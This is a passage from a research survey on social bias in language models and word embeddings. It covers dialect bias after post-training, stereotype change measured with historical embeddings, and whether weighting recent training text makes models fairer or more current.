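Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a more direct experiment, doing the preference training themselves on Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model. The pattern of covert associations barely changed, even when they translated about 75,000 of the training examples into African American English. Llama 3 linked both very bad and very good traits to the dialect, and neutral ones to standard English. Meta's own version of Llama 3, which had far more post-training, had the flattest pattern, but it linked nearly all traits to standard English. Heavy post-training can therefore shift covert associations, but here it did not make them neutral.

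Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training can even worsen biased associations. They compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after post-training. When they asked whether "black" was related to words such as "revolver", biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked the model to assign "black" and "white" to such words, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be random. They explain the rise by saying that the post-trained model reads "black" as a colour, so the word doesn't trigger its safety training. Pushing a smaller Llama model's internal state toward the racial meaning cut the bias from 97.3% to 71.2%.

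A less alarming reading is that the test largely measured associations with colour words. English has "blackmail" and "black market", so a model's matching of "black" with bad things may not reflect a view of people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the biased share was 38.5%, which is below chance. The rise to 91.4% is therefore poor evidence that post-training increased prejudice against Black people.

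Later studies of dialect have found bias in the same direction as the original finding. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits. The standard English versions got better ratings, by a small or moderate margin for most traits, and the margin usually grew when a model saw both versions together. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found a similar bias in a very small sample of 15 sentence pairs. Claude Haiku assigned dialect speakers the job of janitor 14 times and software engineer once, while it assigned standard English speakers janitor 8 times and software engineer 7 times.

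However, the effect can be slight. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, scored adjectives about tenants, neighbours and roommates in ten open-weight models. African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 17% on average. To see how much scores vary for no social reason, they replaced the dialect sentences with sentences about trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. The dialect effects were only modestly larger than the effects of these trivial sentences. Some opposite adjectives, such as "dirty" and "clean", both became more probable.

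Part of the effect may come from unfamiliar text. Abdullah and Orji also tested Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, and found that varieties with higher perplexity drew more negative adjectives. The correlation was 0.92, but it was based on only four varieties. Unfamiliarity also cannot explain the whole effect, because African American English lowered the probability of positive adjectives while Pidgin raised it. The models linked Pidgin speakers in particular with "corrupt" and "foreign", associations that look like learned stereotypes.

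Later studies give less support to the gap between overt and covert associations. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often increased the bias when the models compared two tweets, and *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also reports more bias from naming a dialect than from using it. This may be because post-training has taught models to be careful about race but not about dialects. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey-by-survey comparison on newer models, or run the matched-dialect test on the strongest models of 2026.

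Kondapally and colleagues also tried a method related to counterfactual augmentation, training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard one. The average gap shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others, and results in side-by-side comparisons improved even less reliably. The article is inconsistent about which traits improved, listing intelligence and articulation among them in one passage and among those that got worse in another. Direct correction therefore works best on the measure the developer trained for, which is the same practical weakness it has in word vectors.

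### Who sets the norm?

With better methods, developers would still have to choose a target. For "nurse", they could aim for 50% women to treat the sexes equally, 60% to match recent text, or women's actual share of the profession. The right figure depends on what the program is for, and sometimes the law narrows the choice. No law sets how often nurses in short stories should be women, but many countries forbid racial discrimination in housing, so a tenant-screening program should not mark people down for their dialect.

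Developers often hand such decisions to paid annotators, who disagree. Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, examined posts that an existing dataset classes as subtly sexist. The dataset's three annotators had disagreed 61.7% of the time on posts about gender stereotypes and supposedly fixed differences between men and women. A majority label hides this disagreement, and a model trained on it learns the majority's view as though it were a fact.

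The choice of annotators and their instructions also matters. Field and colleagues describe one study in which feminist and anti-racist activists labelled tweets differently from ordinary crowd workers. In another, annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive if they knew its likely dialect. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an analogy as a stereotype if at least five of ten crowd workers in the United States said it was. Each of these choices is defensible, but a developer who makes them sets a norm, usually for people who had no say in it.

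A model also holds more than one set of norms, so there is no single set to update. Guo and colleagues asked eight models, all from around 2023, to argue both that the posts were sexist and that they were not. All eight produced fluent arguments for both sides. The better ones tended to appeal to care and equality when criticising a post, and to more traditional values when defending it. Training text supplied both positions, and post-training can only change which one a model presents by default.

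### Learning from the direction of moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry, as in the value-lock argument, that AI systems will entrench present views, including moral errors that nobody has noticed yet. To avoid this, they propose that models learn from history how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained Llama 3 models on each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of the time. They used a questionnaire to give each model 19 scores for its values.

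One task asks an AI system to keep up with these values as they change, and another asks it to anticipate them. The score for anticipation is

$$U=\sum_{n}\sum_{m}\max_{k\ge m}\,\langle\phi(\hat s_k),\phi(\theta_n)\rangle,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the system at step $n$, $\hat s_k$ is the model of century $k$, and $\phi$ gives the value scores. The angle brackets measure how similar two sets of scores are. For each century $m$, the formula takes the system's best match among that century and all later ones. A match with the latest century can count in every term, while a match with the earliest can count only once. Qiu and colleagues call this a measure of progress.

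ProgressGym's score measures only closeness to later values, and the fact that values moved in one direction does not mean they should keep moving that way. If the share of "she" for nurses fell from 90% to 60%, extending the trend would give 30% and then zero, and few people would call either fairer than 50%. Trends can also reverse. In the ProgressGym texts, religious content peaks in the sixteenth century and falls steeply after the seventeenth, so a system that extended the trend in 1600 would have predicted ever more religion. The score treats every later century as an improvement, so it cannot detect a change for the worse. Because it compares whole centuries, it also misses reversals that last only a few decades.

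The historical models are also uncertain evidence of past values. Each began as a modern Llama 3, and the yearly models from *Time Machine GPT* showed that further training on older text does not remove later knowledge. Legal documents make up about two thirds of the text, so the values the models reflect for recent centuries may be largely those of courts and legislatures.

Qiu and colleagues present their tasks as starting points, and they treat predicting how values will change as separate from choosing which values to act on. A more careful version could look at why people changed their minds. The abolition of slavery counts as progress because of the arguments against slavery, not because it came later. A system could try to learn which kinds of argument have led to improvements and apply them to present practices. But to train it, someone would first have to judge which past changes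 were improvements, and the project was meant to get that judgement from history.

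## Have the social associations in text changed?

For recency weighting to work, recent text only has to be closer than old text to the associations the developer wants. Nobody has to decide which past changes were moral progress. If writers linked nurses with women as strongly in 1990 as in 1910, a short half-life would discard data without changing the association. If the link had grown stronger, the same half-life would make the model worse. Most of the evidence on whether associations have changed comes from period embeddings, which are static embeddings made separately for each period, usually a decade.

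### Comparing one decade with another

Training fixes the angles between the vectors in an embedding, but not the direction in which the whole arrangement points. If $Q$ is a rotation, so that $Q^\top Q=I$, then

$$(Q\vec a)\cdot(Q\vec b)=\vec a^\top Q^\top Q\,\vec b=\vec a\cdot\vec b,$$

and a rotated copy of an embedding predicts text exactly as well as the original. Chance decides which copy comes out of training. Suppose that "she" is (1, 0) and "nurse" is (0.8, 0.6) in an embedding of the 1950s, and that the same words are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) in an embedding of the 1960s. The cosine between "she" and "nurse" is 0.8 in both decades, so the association has not changed. But the cosine between the two vectors for "nurse" is 0, as though the word had taken on an unrelated meaning.

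Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, dealt with this by rotating each decade's embedding to fit the next one as closely as possible:

$$R^{(t)}=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\ \lVert QW^{(t)}-W^{(t+1)}\rVert_F.$$

The columns of $W^{(t)}$ are the word vectors of decade $t$, and the alignment uses the rotation that minimises the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. After alignment, the distance between a word's vectors in two decades measures how far the word has moved. "Gay" moved from near "cheerful" to near "homosexual", and "broadcast" moved from scattering seed to transmitting signals. The same rotation applies to every word, so if much of the vocabulary shifted together, alignment could hide some of the shift.

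The other approach is to compute cosines between word vectors within each decade and compare them across decades. Rotating an embedding space does not change the cosines within it, so this approach needs no alignment. Association scores, including those of the Word Embedding Association Test, are computed this way, and most research on stereotypes over time uses them.

Hamilton and colleagues tested this second approach on 28 changes that earlier research or the *Oxford English Dictionary* had already documented. The cosines moved in the right direction in at least 96.9% of cases. Searching for unknown changes with aligned vectors was harder. Of the ten words that moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s according to word2vec, the researchers judged that seven had really changed. One of the other three, "romance", was on the list because the covers of novels sometimes carried advertisements.

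### A century of American stereotypes

The best-known study of social associations over time is *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018). To study change across the century, they used nine embeddings released by Hamilton and colleagues, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, based on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. For recent text, they used the Google News vectors. They also trained their own vectors on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, in overlapping three-year windows.

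Their association score is the relative norm distance. Let $v_1$ be the average vector of the words for one group, $v_2$ the average for another, and $M$ the words of interest, such as a list of occupations:

$$\sum_{v_m\in M}\bigl(\lVert v_m-v_1\rVert-\lVert v_m-v_2\rVert\bigr).$$

If men are the first group and women the second, a positive total means that the words lie closer to women. For example, if "nurse" is at (0.8, 0.6), "he" at (0, 1) and "she" at (1, 0), then "nurse" is 0.89 from "he" and 0.63 from "she", which gives a score of +0.26. The cosine-based score for the same vectors is +0.20. The two measures agreed closely in most of the comparisons that Garg and colleagues made, with correlations above 0.95.

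They then checked the scores against records from outside the text. In the table, $r^2$ is the share of the variation between words that the two measures have in common.

| Outside measure | Embedding | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of each occupation, 2015 | Google News | 0.50 |
| Women's share of each occupation, all decades together | Books | 0.24 |
| Hispanic share of each occupation, 2010 | Google News | 0.28 |
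| Asian share of each occupation, 2010 | Google News | 0.07 |
| People's ratings of adjectives as male or female, 1977 and 1990 | Books | 0.10 or more |
| Traits that Princeton students assigned to Chinese people | Books | 0.15 |
| Change in those traits between 1933 and 1969 | Books | 0.47 |

The second row matters most for comparisons over time, because it comes from one line fitted to all the decades together. Adding a separate term for each decade raised $r^2$ only from 0.24 to 0.30, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women whether the books came from the 1920s or the 1980s. If that correspondence had changed, the score could have fallen even when the share of women had not.

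An $r^2$ of 0.24 is still low, with women's share of a job leaving about three quarters of the variation unexplained. These scores are therefore much better for averages over many words than for single words. The last row looks stronger but is based on at most 15 traits.

Averaged over occupations, the scores moved steadily toward women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of those jobs grew. This is the desired direction, and part of the shift reflects the change in the workforce. The scores also reflect stereotypes. In every decade, a job with equal numbers of men and women was still closer to the male words. Garg and colleagues also compared the scores with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. After they removed the part of both measures that the workforce's gender makeup could explain, the two still had a correlation of 0.81.

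Adjectives can be used to measure stereotypes independently of who held which job. Garg and colleagues scored a long list of adjectives by how closely they were associated with women in each decade, then correlated the scores for every pair of decades. The decades fell into two blocks, one up to the 1960s and one from the 1970s. The scores changed more between the 1960s and 1970s than between any other neighbouring decades, and this change coincides with the height of the American women's movement.

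From 1960 to 1990, adjectives of competence such as "intelligent" and "logical" moved toward women by 0.005 per decade. At that rate, they would have become neutral a little after 2020. Adjectives of physical appearance showed no significant trend. The ten adjectives most strongly associated with women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "morbid" and "emotional" in 1990. "Hysterical" was among the top five in 1920 but outside the top hundred by 1990. A developer who replaced an embedding's 1910 training text with text from 1990 would therefore have exchanged one set of stereotypes for another, while slightly reducing the male bias in adjectives of competence.

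The words associated with Asian Americans changed more. Garg and colleagues used 20 surnames, most of them Chinese, to represent the group and compared them with common white surnames.

| Decade | Some of the ten most Asian-associated adjectives |
|---|---|
| 1910 | barbaric, monstrous, hateful, cruel, bizarre |
| 1950 | disorganized, outrageous, unstable, venomous, disobedient |
| 1990 | inhibited, passive, complacent, sensitive, hearty |

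Words for outsiders became less associated with Asian names throughout the century, except around the Second World War. The list for 1990 is clearly less hostile, though "passive" and "inhibited" are stereotypes that Asian Americans still face. Garg and colleagues link one break, between the 1950s and the 1960s, to the immigration that followed the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965. Half of the books in the 1960s embedding were published in or before 1965, so this explanation is at best partial.

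In their *New York Times* data, words for Islam were closer than words for Christianity to words such as "terror" and "bomb" throughout the period, and the gap widened after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after the attacks of September 2001. A model trained in 2003 with a short half-life would have linked Muslims with terrorism more strongly than one that gave every year equal weight.

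### Two centuries, fourteen groups

In *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings* (2022), Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji looked for the words most associated with each group, whereas Garg and colleagues had chosen most of their word lists in advance. They used the embeddings that Hamilton and colleagues had trained on about 850 billion words of Google Books, one for each of the 20 decades from 1800 to 1999. For 14 groups, they measured the average cosine between the group's labels and nearly 14,000 words, including more than 600 personality traits. They then subtracted the figure for a comparison group (white for Black, rich for poor and so on) to find the traits most distinctive of each group. To measure tone, they averaged present-day ratings of how positive or negative those traits are, on a scale from −4 to +4.

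The traits associated with each group changed quickly. On average, only 34% of a group's top ten traits in one decade were still in its top ten in the next, and the figure for the top fifty was 48%. Nine of the 14 groups had no significant trend in how positive their traits were over the two centuries. Traits for Black people, for example, included "lonely", "rebellious" and "deceitful" in 1800, "untidy" and "spiteful" in 1900, and "greedy" and "egotistical" in 1990. Traits for fat, Native American, Asian and young people became less positive. Only those for poor people became more positive, going from strongly to weakly negative, though "helpless" was their top trait in all twenty decades.

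Charlesworth reached a similar conclusion in later work on 115 years of text, which also drew on the *New York Times* and Common Crawl. In Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century*, she describes "hidden messages that continue to persist" beneath apparent progress.

If the tone of text about a group has stayed the same for 200 years, favouring recent text will not improve it, whatever the half-life. But the average tone of a group's ten most distinctive traits can stay the same even as those traits become less distinctive, because the list always contains ten traits. For example, if "lazy" were 0.10 closer to Black labels than to white labels in one century and 0.02 closer in the next, it could still head the list both times. The average tone could then be identical, even though the difference had shrunk by four fifths.

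Charlesworth and colleagues also report a measure that is sensitive to such a weakening. For each decade, they correlated one group's trait scores with those of its comparison group. A higher correlation means that books described the two groups more similarly.

| Groups compared | 1800 | 1850 | 1900 | 1950 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| White and Asian | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
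| White and Black | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| White and Native American | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Rich and poor | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

By 1990, the descriptions of most pairs of groups were more similar than in 1800. The increase in similarity for men and women is the clearest sign in the study that gender associations have weakened, although the top words still include "dependent" for women and "shrewd" for men. The descriptions of Black and white people moved apart for a hundred years before they converged, so favouring recent books in 1900 would have made the difference between them larger.

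Better measurement could explain some of the rise. Random noise lowers correlations, and Google Books contains far more text from 1990 than from 1800. When Charlesworth and colleagues repeated the analysis on the smaller Corpus of Historical American English, which has a balanced mix of genres, they found the convergence less consistently, but their other results were similar.

The stable tone also conflicts with surveys of stereotypes that began in 1933. In these surveys, the share of Princeton students who chose "lazy" as typical of Black Americans fell from 75% to 11% by the 2000s. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that more guarded survey answers explain part of the difference, and note that books are slow to reflect changes in attitudes. A manuscript takes time to reach print, publishers reissue old titles, and a history written in 1980 may describe how people thought in 1800.

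These delays are measurement errors in a study of public opinion, but they are part of the problem for someone training a model, because the model learns from the text and not from the opinions. "Slave" was among the words consistently linked with Black people, and much of that association in recent decades presumably comes from historians writing about slavery. Their books are new, so recency weighting would keep them at full weight.

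### Japan and South Africa

Nearly all of this evidence is American or at least in English. In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained a separate word2vec embedding for each year of the twentieth century on short word sequences from books and magazines in Japan's national library. They measured how much closer 85 words about the home, 551 about work and 35 about politics were to 20 female words than to 20 male ones, leaving out 1999 because that year's embedding was poor. The series is divided at 1945, the year the war ended. Under the American-led occupation that followed, Japanese women gained the vote and legal equality at work.

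| Words | Yearly trend, 1900–1944 | Yearly trend, 1946–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | −0.00008 (not significant) | +0.00005 (not significant) |
| Work | −0.00017 | +0.00016 |
| Politics | −0.00027 | +0.00023 |

Words for work and politics became more male before the war and less male after it, while words for the home stayed female throughout. Multiplying each yearly trend by the number of years it covers gives a shift for politics of about 0.012 towards male before the war and about 0.012 back after it. For work, the shifts were about 0.007 and 0.008. Leaving aside any jump in 1945 itself, politics was roughly back at its 1900 level half a century after the war.

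Recent text was therefore the worse choice for the first half of the century. A Japanese developer in 1940 who wanted politics to sound less male would have done better with books from 1905. Sakai and colleagues offer two explanations for the prewar trend, and cannot say how much each contributed. Censorship and the takeover of women's organisations by the state pushed women out of public writing, and the authorities encouraged nationalist and military publications, which would have tied words like "imperial decree" more firmly to men. By their estimate, 92% of book authors were men in 1944 and 66% in 1998. So the associations may have changed partly because different people were writing. The mix of book genres hardly changed, which removes one alternative explanation, at least for the books. (The library's data give no genre for magazines.)

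Sakai and colleagues checked scores for 18 occupations against census figures. The correlation was 0.36, giving an $r^2$ of 0.13, somewhat lower than the American figure.

Their summary of earlier research on English text gives more support to the idea that gender associations have weakened. One group of researchers found that "nurse" became less female and "engineer" less male between the 1900s and the 1990s, though neither became neutral, and that "journalist" changed from male to female after the early 1950s. Another found that the links between men and careers or science, and between women and family or the arts, had weakened. The invented fall for "nurse" from 90% to 60% is therefore in the right direction, though the real figures may differ.

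South Africa is a different kind of test because apartheid ended in 1994 and later governments set out to transform institutions, including the press. *The news in black and white* (2025) trained word2vec on articles about COVID-19 vaccination from 76 South African news sources. It found consistent race bias in how the articles covered social and economic matters. The results for health were weaker and mixed, and the researchers think these probably depend on the choice of articles.

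All of that text is recent, so favouring recent text would not have avoided the bias. But the study covers one topic at one point in time, with no embedding from 1985 for comparison, so the bias could have been several times stronger under apartheid. The closest thing to a comparison over time is research that did not use embeddings. *Racism in South African newspapers persists*, an article in The Conversation, reports that a change from white to considerable Black ownership did not significantly alter racist clichés in the papers, such as the portrayal of Black protesters as excessively violent.

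### Change where none is possible

Two embeddings of the same decade differ if they come from different samples of its books. *Outta Control* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2017) measured how much of the apparent change in word meanings comes from such sampling differences. The study took ten million five-word sequences of English fiction for each year from 1900 to 1999 and sorted them by decade. It then shuffled the sequences between decades to make a control corpus in which every "decade" contained an even mixture of the whole century. Word meanings cannot change between these shuffled decades, but the method still showed change in all of them, though less than in the real ones.

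A short derivation shows why it had to. Let $x$ and $y$ be vectors of length 1 for the same word, from two independent samples of the same text. The squared distance between them is $2-2\,x\cdot y$, so the expected cosine distance is

$$E[1-x\cdot y]=\tfrac12E\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(x_i).$$

The expected distance equals the total sampling variance of the vector. It is above zero whenever there is any noise, and fewer mentions mean more noise.

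Hamilton and colleagues proposed a law that frequent words change meaning more slowly. Dubossarsky and colleagues found a correlation of −0.748 between frequency and apparent change in the real corpus, and −0.747 in the shuffled one. In a more detailed model, frequency explained 67% of the variation in the real corpus and 56% in the shuffled one. They concluded that the effect might exist but was far smaller than Hamilton and colleagues had claimed. *Word Embeddings* (2020) argues in response that much of the noise is avoidable. In its experiments, averaging several aligned embeddings of each period gave clearly different results for the real and shuffled corpora.

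Noise affects some of the findings about stereotypes much more than others. A distance between two vectors can't be negative, so noise always adds to it. Association scores can err in either direction, so their errors tend to cancel in an average over hundreds of occupations or a trend over many years. The movement of job words toward women in both countries is therefore fairly reliable. Lists of top traits are less reliable, because a small random change in a score can push one trait off the list and another onto it. Some of the rapid turnover that Charlesworth and colleagues found probably comes from noise.

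A change in the mix of books could explain the break in gendered adjectives between the 1960s and the 1970s. Uniform noise would not, because it would lower the correlation between every pair of decades by about the same amount. Nobody seems to have run the shuffled-decade control on social association scores, although it would take little effort.

### Small groups

Charlesworth and colleagues found that associations with racial and national groups changed more over 200 years than those with men, women, the old or the poor. They interpret this as support for a theory that race is an arbitrary category, while age and gender have mattered throughout human evolution. But books mention men and women far more often than Hispanic people, and rarer words seem to change more even when their use has stayed the same.

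Their figures allow a rough correction for noise. Real change between 1800 and 1810 was presumably small, so the correlation between a group's trait scores in those two years shows how consistent the method is. Dividing the correlation between 1800 and 1990 by the correlation between 1800 and 1810 removes much of the effect of noise.

| Group | 1800 with 1810 | 1800 with 1990 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
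| Women | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Men | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Black | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Irish | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Asian | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Native American | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Hispanic | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Before the correction, associations with Black people look much less stable than those with men, but afterwards there is hardly any difference. The figures for Hispanic and Native American people remain low, so noise does not explain everything. All the racial and national groups in the study still rank below all the others, though the narrowest gap between the two sets shrinks from 0.09 to 0.03.

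Some groups are too hard to measure. Garg and colleagues left out Black Americans, a serious gap in a study of American stereotypes, because their procedure produced nearly the same list of surnames for Black and white people. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* started with 93 stigmatised identities but had to merge some of them because single words could not tell them apart. Its embeddings also exclude any word with fewer than 500 occurrences. Such research misses groups that writers rarely named, and a short half-life also leaves a model with the least evidence about these groups.

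*Tracing Bias to Its Sources*, a follow-up on South African news outlets, trained ten embeddings on different resamples of 27,140 articles. The differences among the ten show how much noise can skew the results from a single embedding.

### Different books, different meanings

Google Books contains roughly 6% of all books ever published, and the mix varies from decade to decade. When Hamilton and colleagues looked for the words that had changed most across all genres, scientific terms filled the list because the mix of books had changed, so they switched to fiction. They also discarded the 2000s because Google had changed how it selected books.

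The trait lists of Charlesworth and colleagues show signs of the same problem. In 1990, "antisocial" was among the top ten traits for Hispanic, young and fat people, and "abusive" was among those for Hispanic people and women. These lists read like the vocabulary of psychology textbooks. The top traits for fat people included "jolly" and "generous" in 1900, and "patient" and "negligent" in 1950. Charlesworth and colleagues suspect that "patient" here is the noun, from books about patients with obesity. A growing share of medical books could make the traits for fat people less positive even if novelists still wrote about jolly fat men. The genre-balanced corpus gave similar results, so this problem is less worrying for the study's overall finding on tone than for its findings on individual groups.

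Because a static vector mixes all of a word's meanings, a change in meaning can look like a change in attitude. "Fair", one of the traits most associated with women, can mean just, pale or pretty. Charlesworth and colleagues chose groups whose labels had kept fairly stable dictionary meanings, and found that changes in a trait's meaning did not fully explain changes in its links with groups. Garg and colleagues dropped ambiguous occupations such as "conductor".

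Political vocabulary can cause the same confusion. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes Rodman's analysis of 3,105 *New York Times* articles with "equality" in the headline. "Social" moved away from "equality" between 1855 and 1955 and later moved back toward it. The first shift occurred because writers gradually stopped using "social equality" as a euphemism in connection with racial segregation, but someone who saw only the numbers might conclude that Americans had lost interest in social equality for a century.

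### How much a half-life could gain

The book embeddings in these studies all end before 2000, and the newspaper series of Garg and colleagues ends in 2005, so they predate Black Lives Matter and #MeToo, the movements the value-lock argument draws on. They also exclude the web pages and forums from which most language models learn. Associations on social media may change faster than those in books, or in a different direction.

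In the period they do cover, competence adjectives moved toward women by 0.005 per decade. The projected date of neutrality implies that these words still leaned toward men by a little over 0.015 in 1990. If the trend had been steady, a 1990 corpus whose text was 20 years old on average would have shown a lean of about 0.025, well over 50% larger than the lean in text written that year.

Weighting that corpus with a half-life of six years would have reduced the average age to about eight years and the lean to about 0.02. Shortening the half-life to 1.4 years would have reduced the lean by only another 0.003 and made scores much noisier for any group that books rarely mention.

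## Does recent training data make a model current?

Most tests of recent training text concern prediction and facts, which researchers can check against next year's documents or dated answers. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on labelled examples from one period and tested it on another. Across eight tasks, a five-year gap lowered scores by as little as one point out of 100, for guessing the rating that went with a restaurant review, and as much as 40, for telling whether a Republican or a Democratic politician had written a tweet. Extra pretraining on newer unlabelled text recovered little of the loss. A model fine-tuned on political tweets from 2015 scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020, or 50.8 if the researchers first pretrained it further on unlabelled 2020 tweets. Fine-tuning on labelled 2020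 tweets brought the score to 78.0. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), which studied pretraining itself, concluded that the age of the documents has a significant effect on a model's later behaviour, and that fine-tuning reduces the effect without eliminating it.

### A separate model for each year

The simplest way to test how the age of training text affects a model is to train models that differ only in that respect. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, from October 2026, comes close to doing this. The researchers pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three large collections of web text, using 8.2 billion tokens for each model. The longest collection runs from 2013 to 2025.

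Let $L(s,t)$ be the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$. Some years are harder to predict than others, so the researchers compared each model with the one trained on the test year itself:

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t).$$

In all three collections, this excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the two years. On average, it grew faster when a model trained on an earlier year was tested on a later one than in the reverse case.

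People in 2024 still write about the events and products of 2015, but nobody in 2015 could write about those of 2024, which surely explains part of the asymmetry. But the years here are when pages were crawled, not when they were written, and a 2024 crawl picks up many pages from 2015 that are still online. Some of the asymmetry may come from these older pages and have little to do with how language changes.

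People always use a model after its training text was written, and a time gap in that direction harms prediction more than a gap in the other. If a developer has to err, training text that is too new will harm prediction less than text that is too old.

### Five years or all of them

Developers don't train on a single year of text, so in a second experiment the researchers trained two kinds of model for each of several cutoff years, one on all the web text up to that year and the other on only the last five years. They measured perplexity on text from the following year and repeated the comparison with five training recipes. The five-year models usually did better on web text and on PubMed, a database of medical research. On arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication, neither kind had a clear advantage.

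Both kinds of model read the same amount of text, so each old page in the all-years models took the place of a newer one, which favours the five-year window. A developer who is running out of text must instead choose between training on old pages and repeating new ones. The researchers also compared only a hard window with equal weights. They recommend keeping old text but sampling it less often as it ages, which is a sensible guess, but they did not test it.

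The better choice can also change over time. When the researchers chose between the two kinds of model using scores on the latest year's text, they picked the better one in 97% of cases. With scores that were five years old, they picked the better one for web text only 51% of the time, about what chance would give. Old scores still worked for PubMed and arXiv. A developer who found the right window for web text in 2020 would therefore have to look for it again.

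Recent text helped more consistently in the later stages of training. The researchers continued pretraining each finished model on only 1.6 million tokens of PubMed or arXiv text from a single year, then tested it on the next year's text. Text from the most recent year always worked best for PubMed and worked best in 12 of 18 cases for arXiv. Five-year-old arXiv text always did worse than current text.

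They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to read a description of a software vulnerability and name the type of programming weakness behind it. With the same number of labelled examples, training only on those from the most recent year gave accuracy 2.63 percentage points higher, on average, than training on those from all earlier years. The gain appeared in all 20 combinations of test year and number of examples. This fits Luu and colleagues' finding on the value of fresh labels, but it applies to a team deciding which examples to pay experts to label. A team that already has ten years of labels gives up nothing by using them all, a case the experiment did not test.

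### What next year's web rewards

A lower perplexity on next year's web text may not mean that a model has learned anything new about the world. Web text also changes in other ways, and a model trained on a recent window gets a lower perplexity by predicting those changes too. The same researchers found that documents had grown longer since 2013, that their text had become easier to compress, and that the mix of topics had moved steadily away from where it started. They also averaged the document embeddings for each year and found that one collection's average had moved about as far over time as the distance between two of the collections in 2013.

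The model also gets credit for predicting text that other models wrote, which became much more common in newer crawls after the release of ChatGPT. The program used to estimate this increase can make mistakes, but a steady rate of false alarms would have shown up in the earlier years too. Four expressions typical of chatbots, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", also became more frequent over the same period.

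Most of the other changes began years before ChatGPT, so AI-written text can't have started them, although it may have sped them up. AI-written text also complicates the case for favouring recent training text. If next year's web contains more chatbot prose, a model trained on a lot of it will predict that web better. That model is current in a narrow sense, but a page that a chatbot wrote in 2025 may repeat what was true in 2023.

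### One model, 114 monthly crawls

Li and colleagues studied what happens when a developer updates a single model every month. Their main model, which has three billion parameters, started with the May 2013 crawl and went through 113 updates, up to July 2024. The longer runs used 440 billion tokens, with 110 billion from the first month and about 2.9 billion for each update.

If replay gives every month an equal share of the training tokens, the new month's share shrinks with every update. By July 2024 it is 1/114, or about 26 million tokens.

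The table gives each method's perplexity relative to that of a model trained from scratch on all the months together; lower is better. Some of the scores are negative partly because that model was trained on half as many tokens as the updated ones.

| Method | Current month | Older months | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | −1.1% | +8.5% | +15.6% |
| Half of each update new, half old | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
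| All months equal | +4.5% | +0.1% | +17.8% |
| New model from scratch every two years | +3.8% | −0.3% | +17.7% |

Without replay, the model predicted the month it had just been trained on very well but forgot much of the earlier text. Using half of each update to replay old text removed nearly all of the forgetting and lowered performance on the current month by less than two percentage points. Treating all months alike lowered performance on current text by nearly four more points, with almost no further improvement on older text. For general web text, a developer can therefore get most of the benefit of recent data without losing much performance on older text.

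Replay also saves computing. Li and colleagues combined the half-and-half rule with smaller steps in each successive update. The resulting model used 62% less computing than the regularly retrained ones, matched them on older months and beat them on current ones.

The largest numbers are in the last column, which covers text written after each version's training ended, on average several years later. Varying the amount of replay changes this score by about two points, whereas not having seen the later text worsens it by around sixteen. How often a developer updates the model matters more for prediction than how they divide up the text in each update.

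Model size made less difference than replay did. In runs half as long and without replay, the loss on older months was 8.2% for a one-billion-parameter model and 7.5% for a three-billion-parameter model.

### Exponential replay

Exponential replay, which halves an earlier month's share for every ten months of age, is the closest thing in the study to a half-life. In the shorter runs, it was 3.9% worse than the comparison model on the current month and 3.8% worse on older months. The flat rule that gives the new month a 70% share did better, at 3.6% worse on the current month and 2.8% worse on older months.

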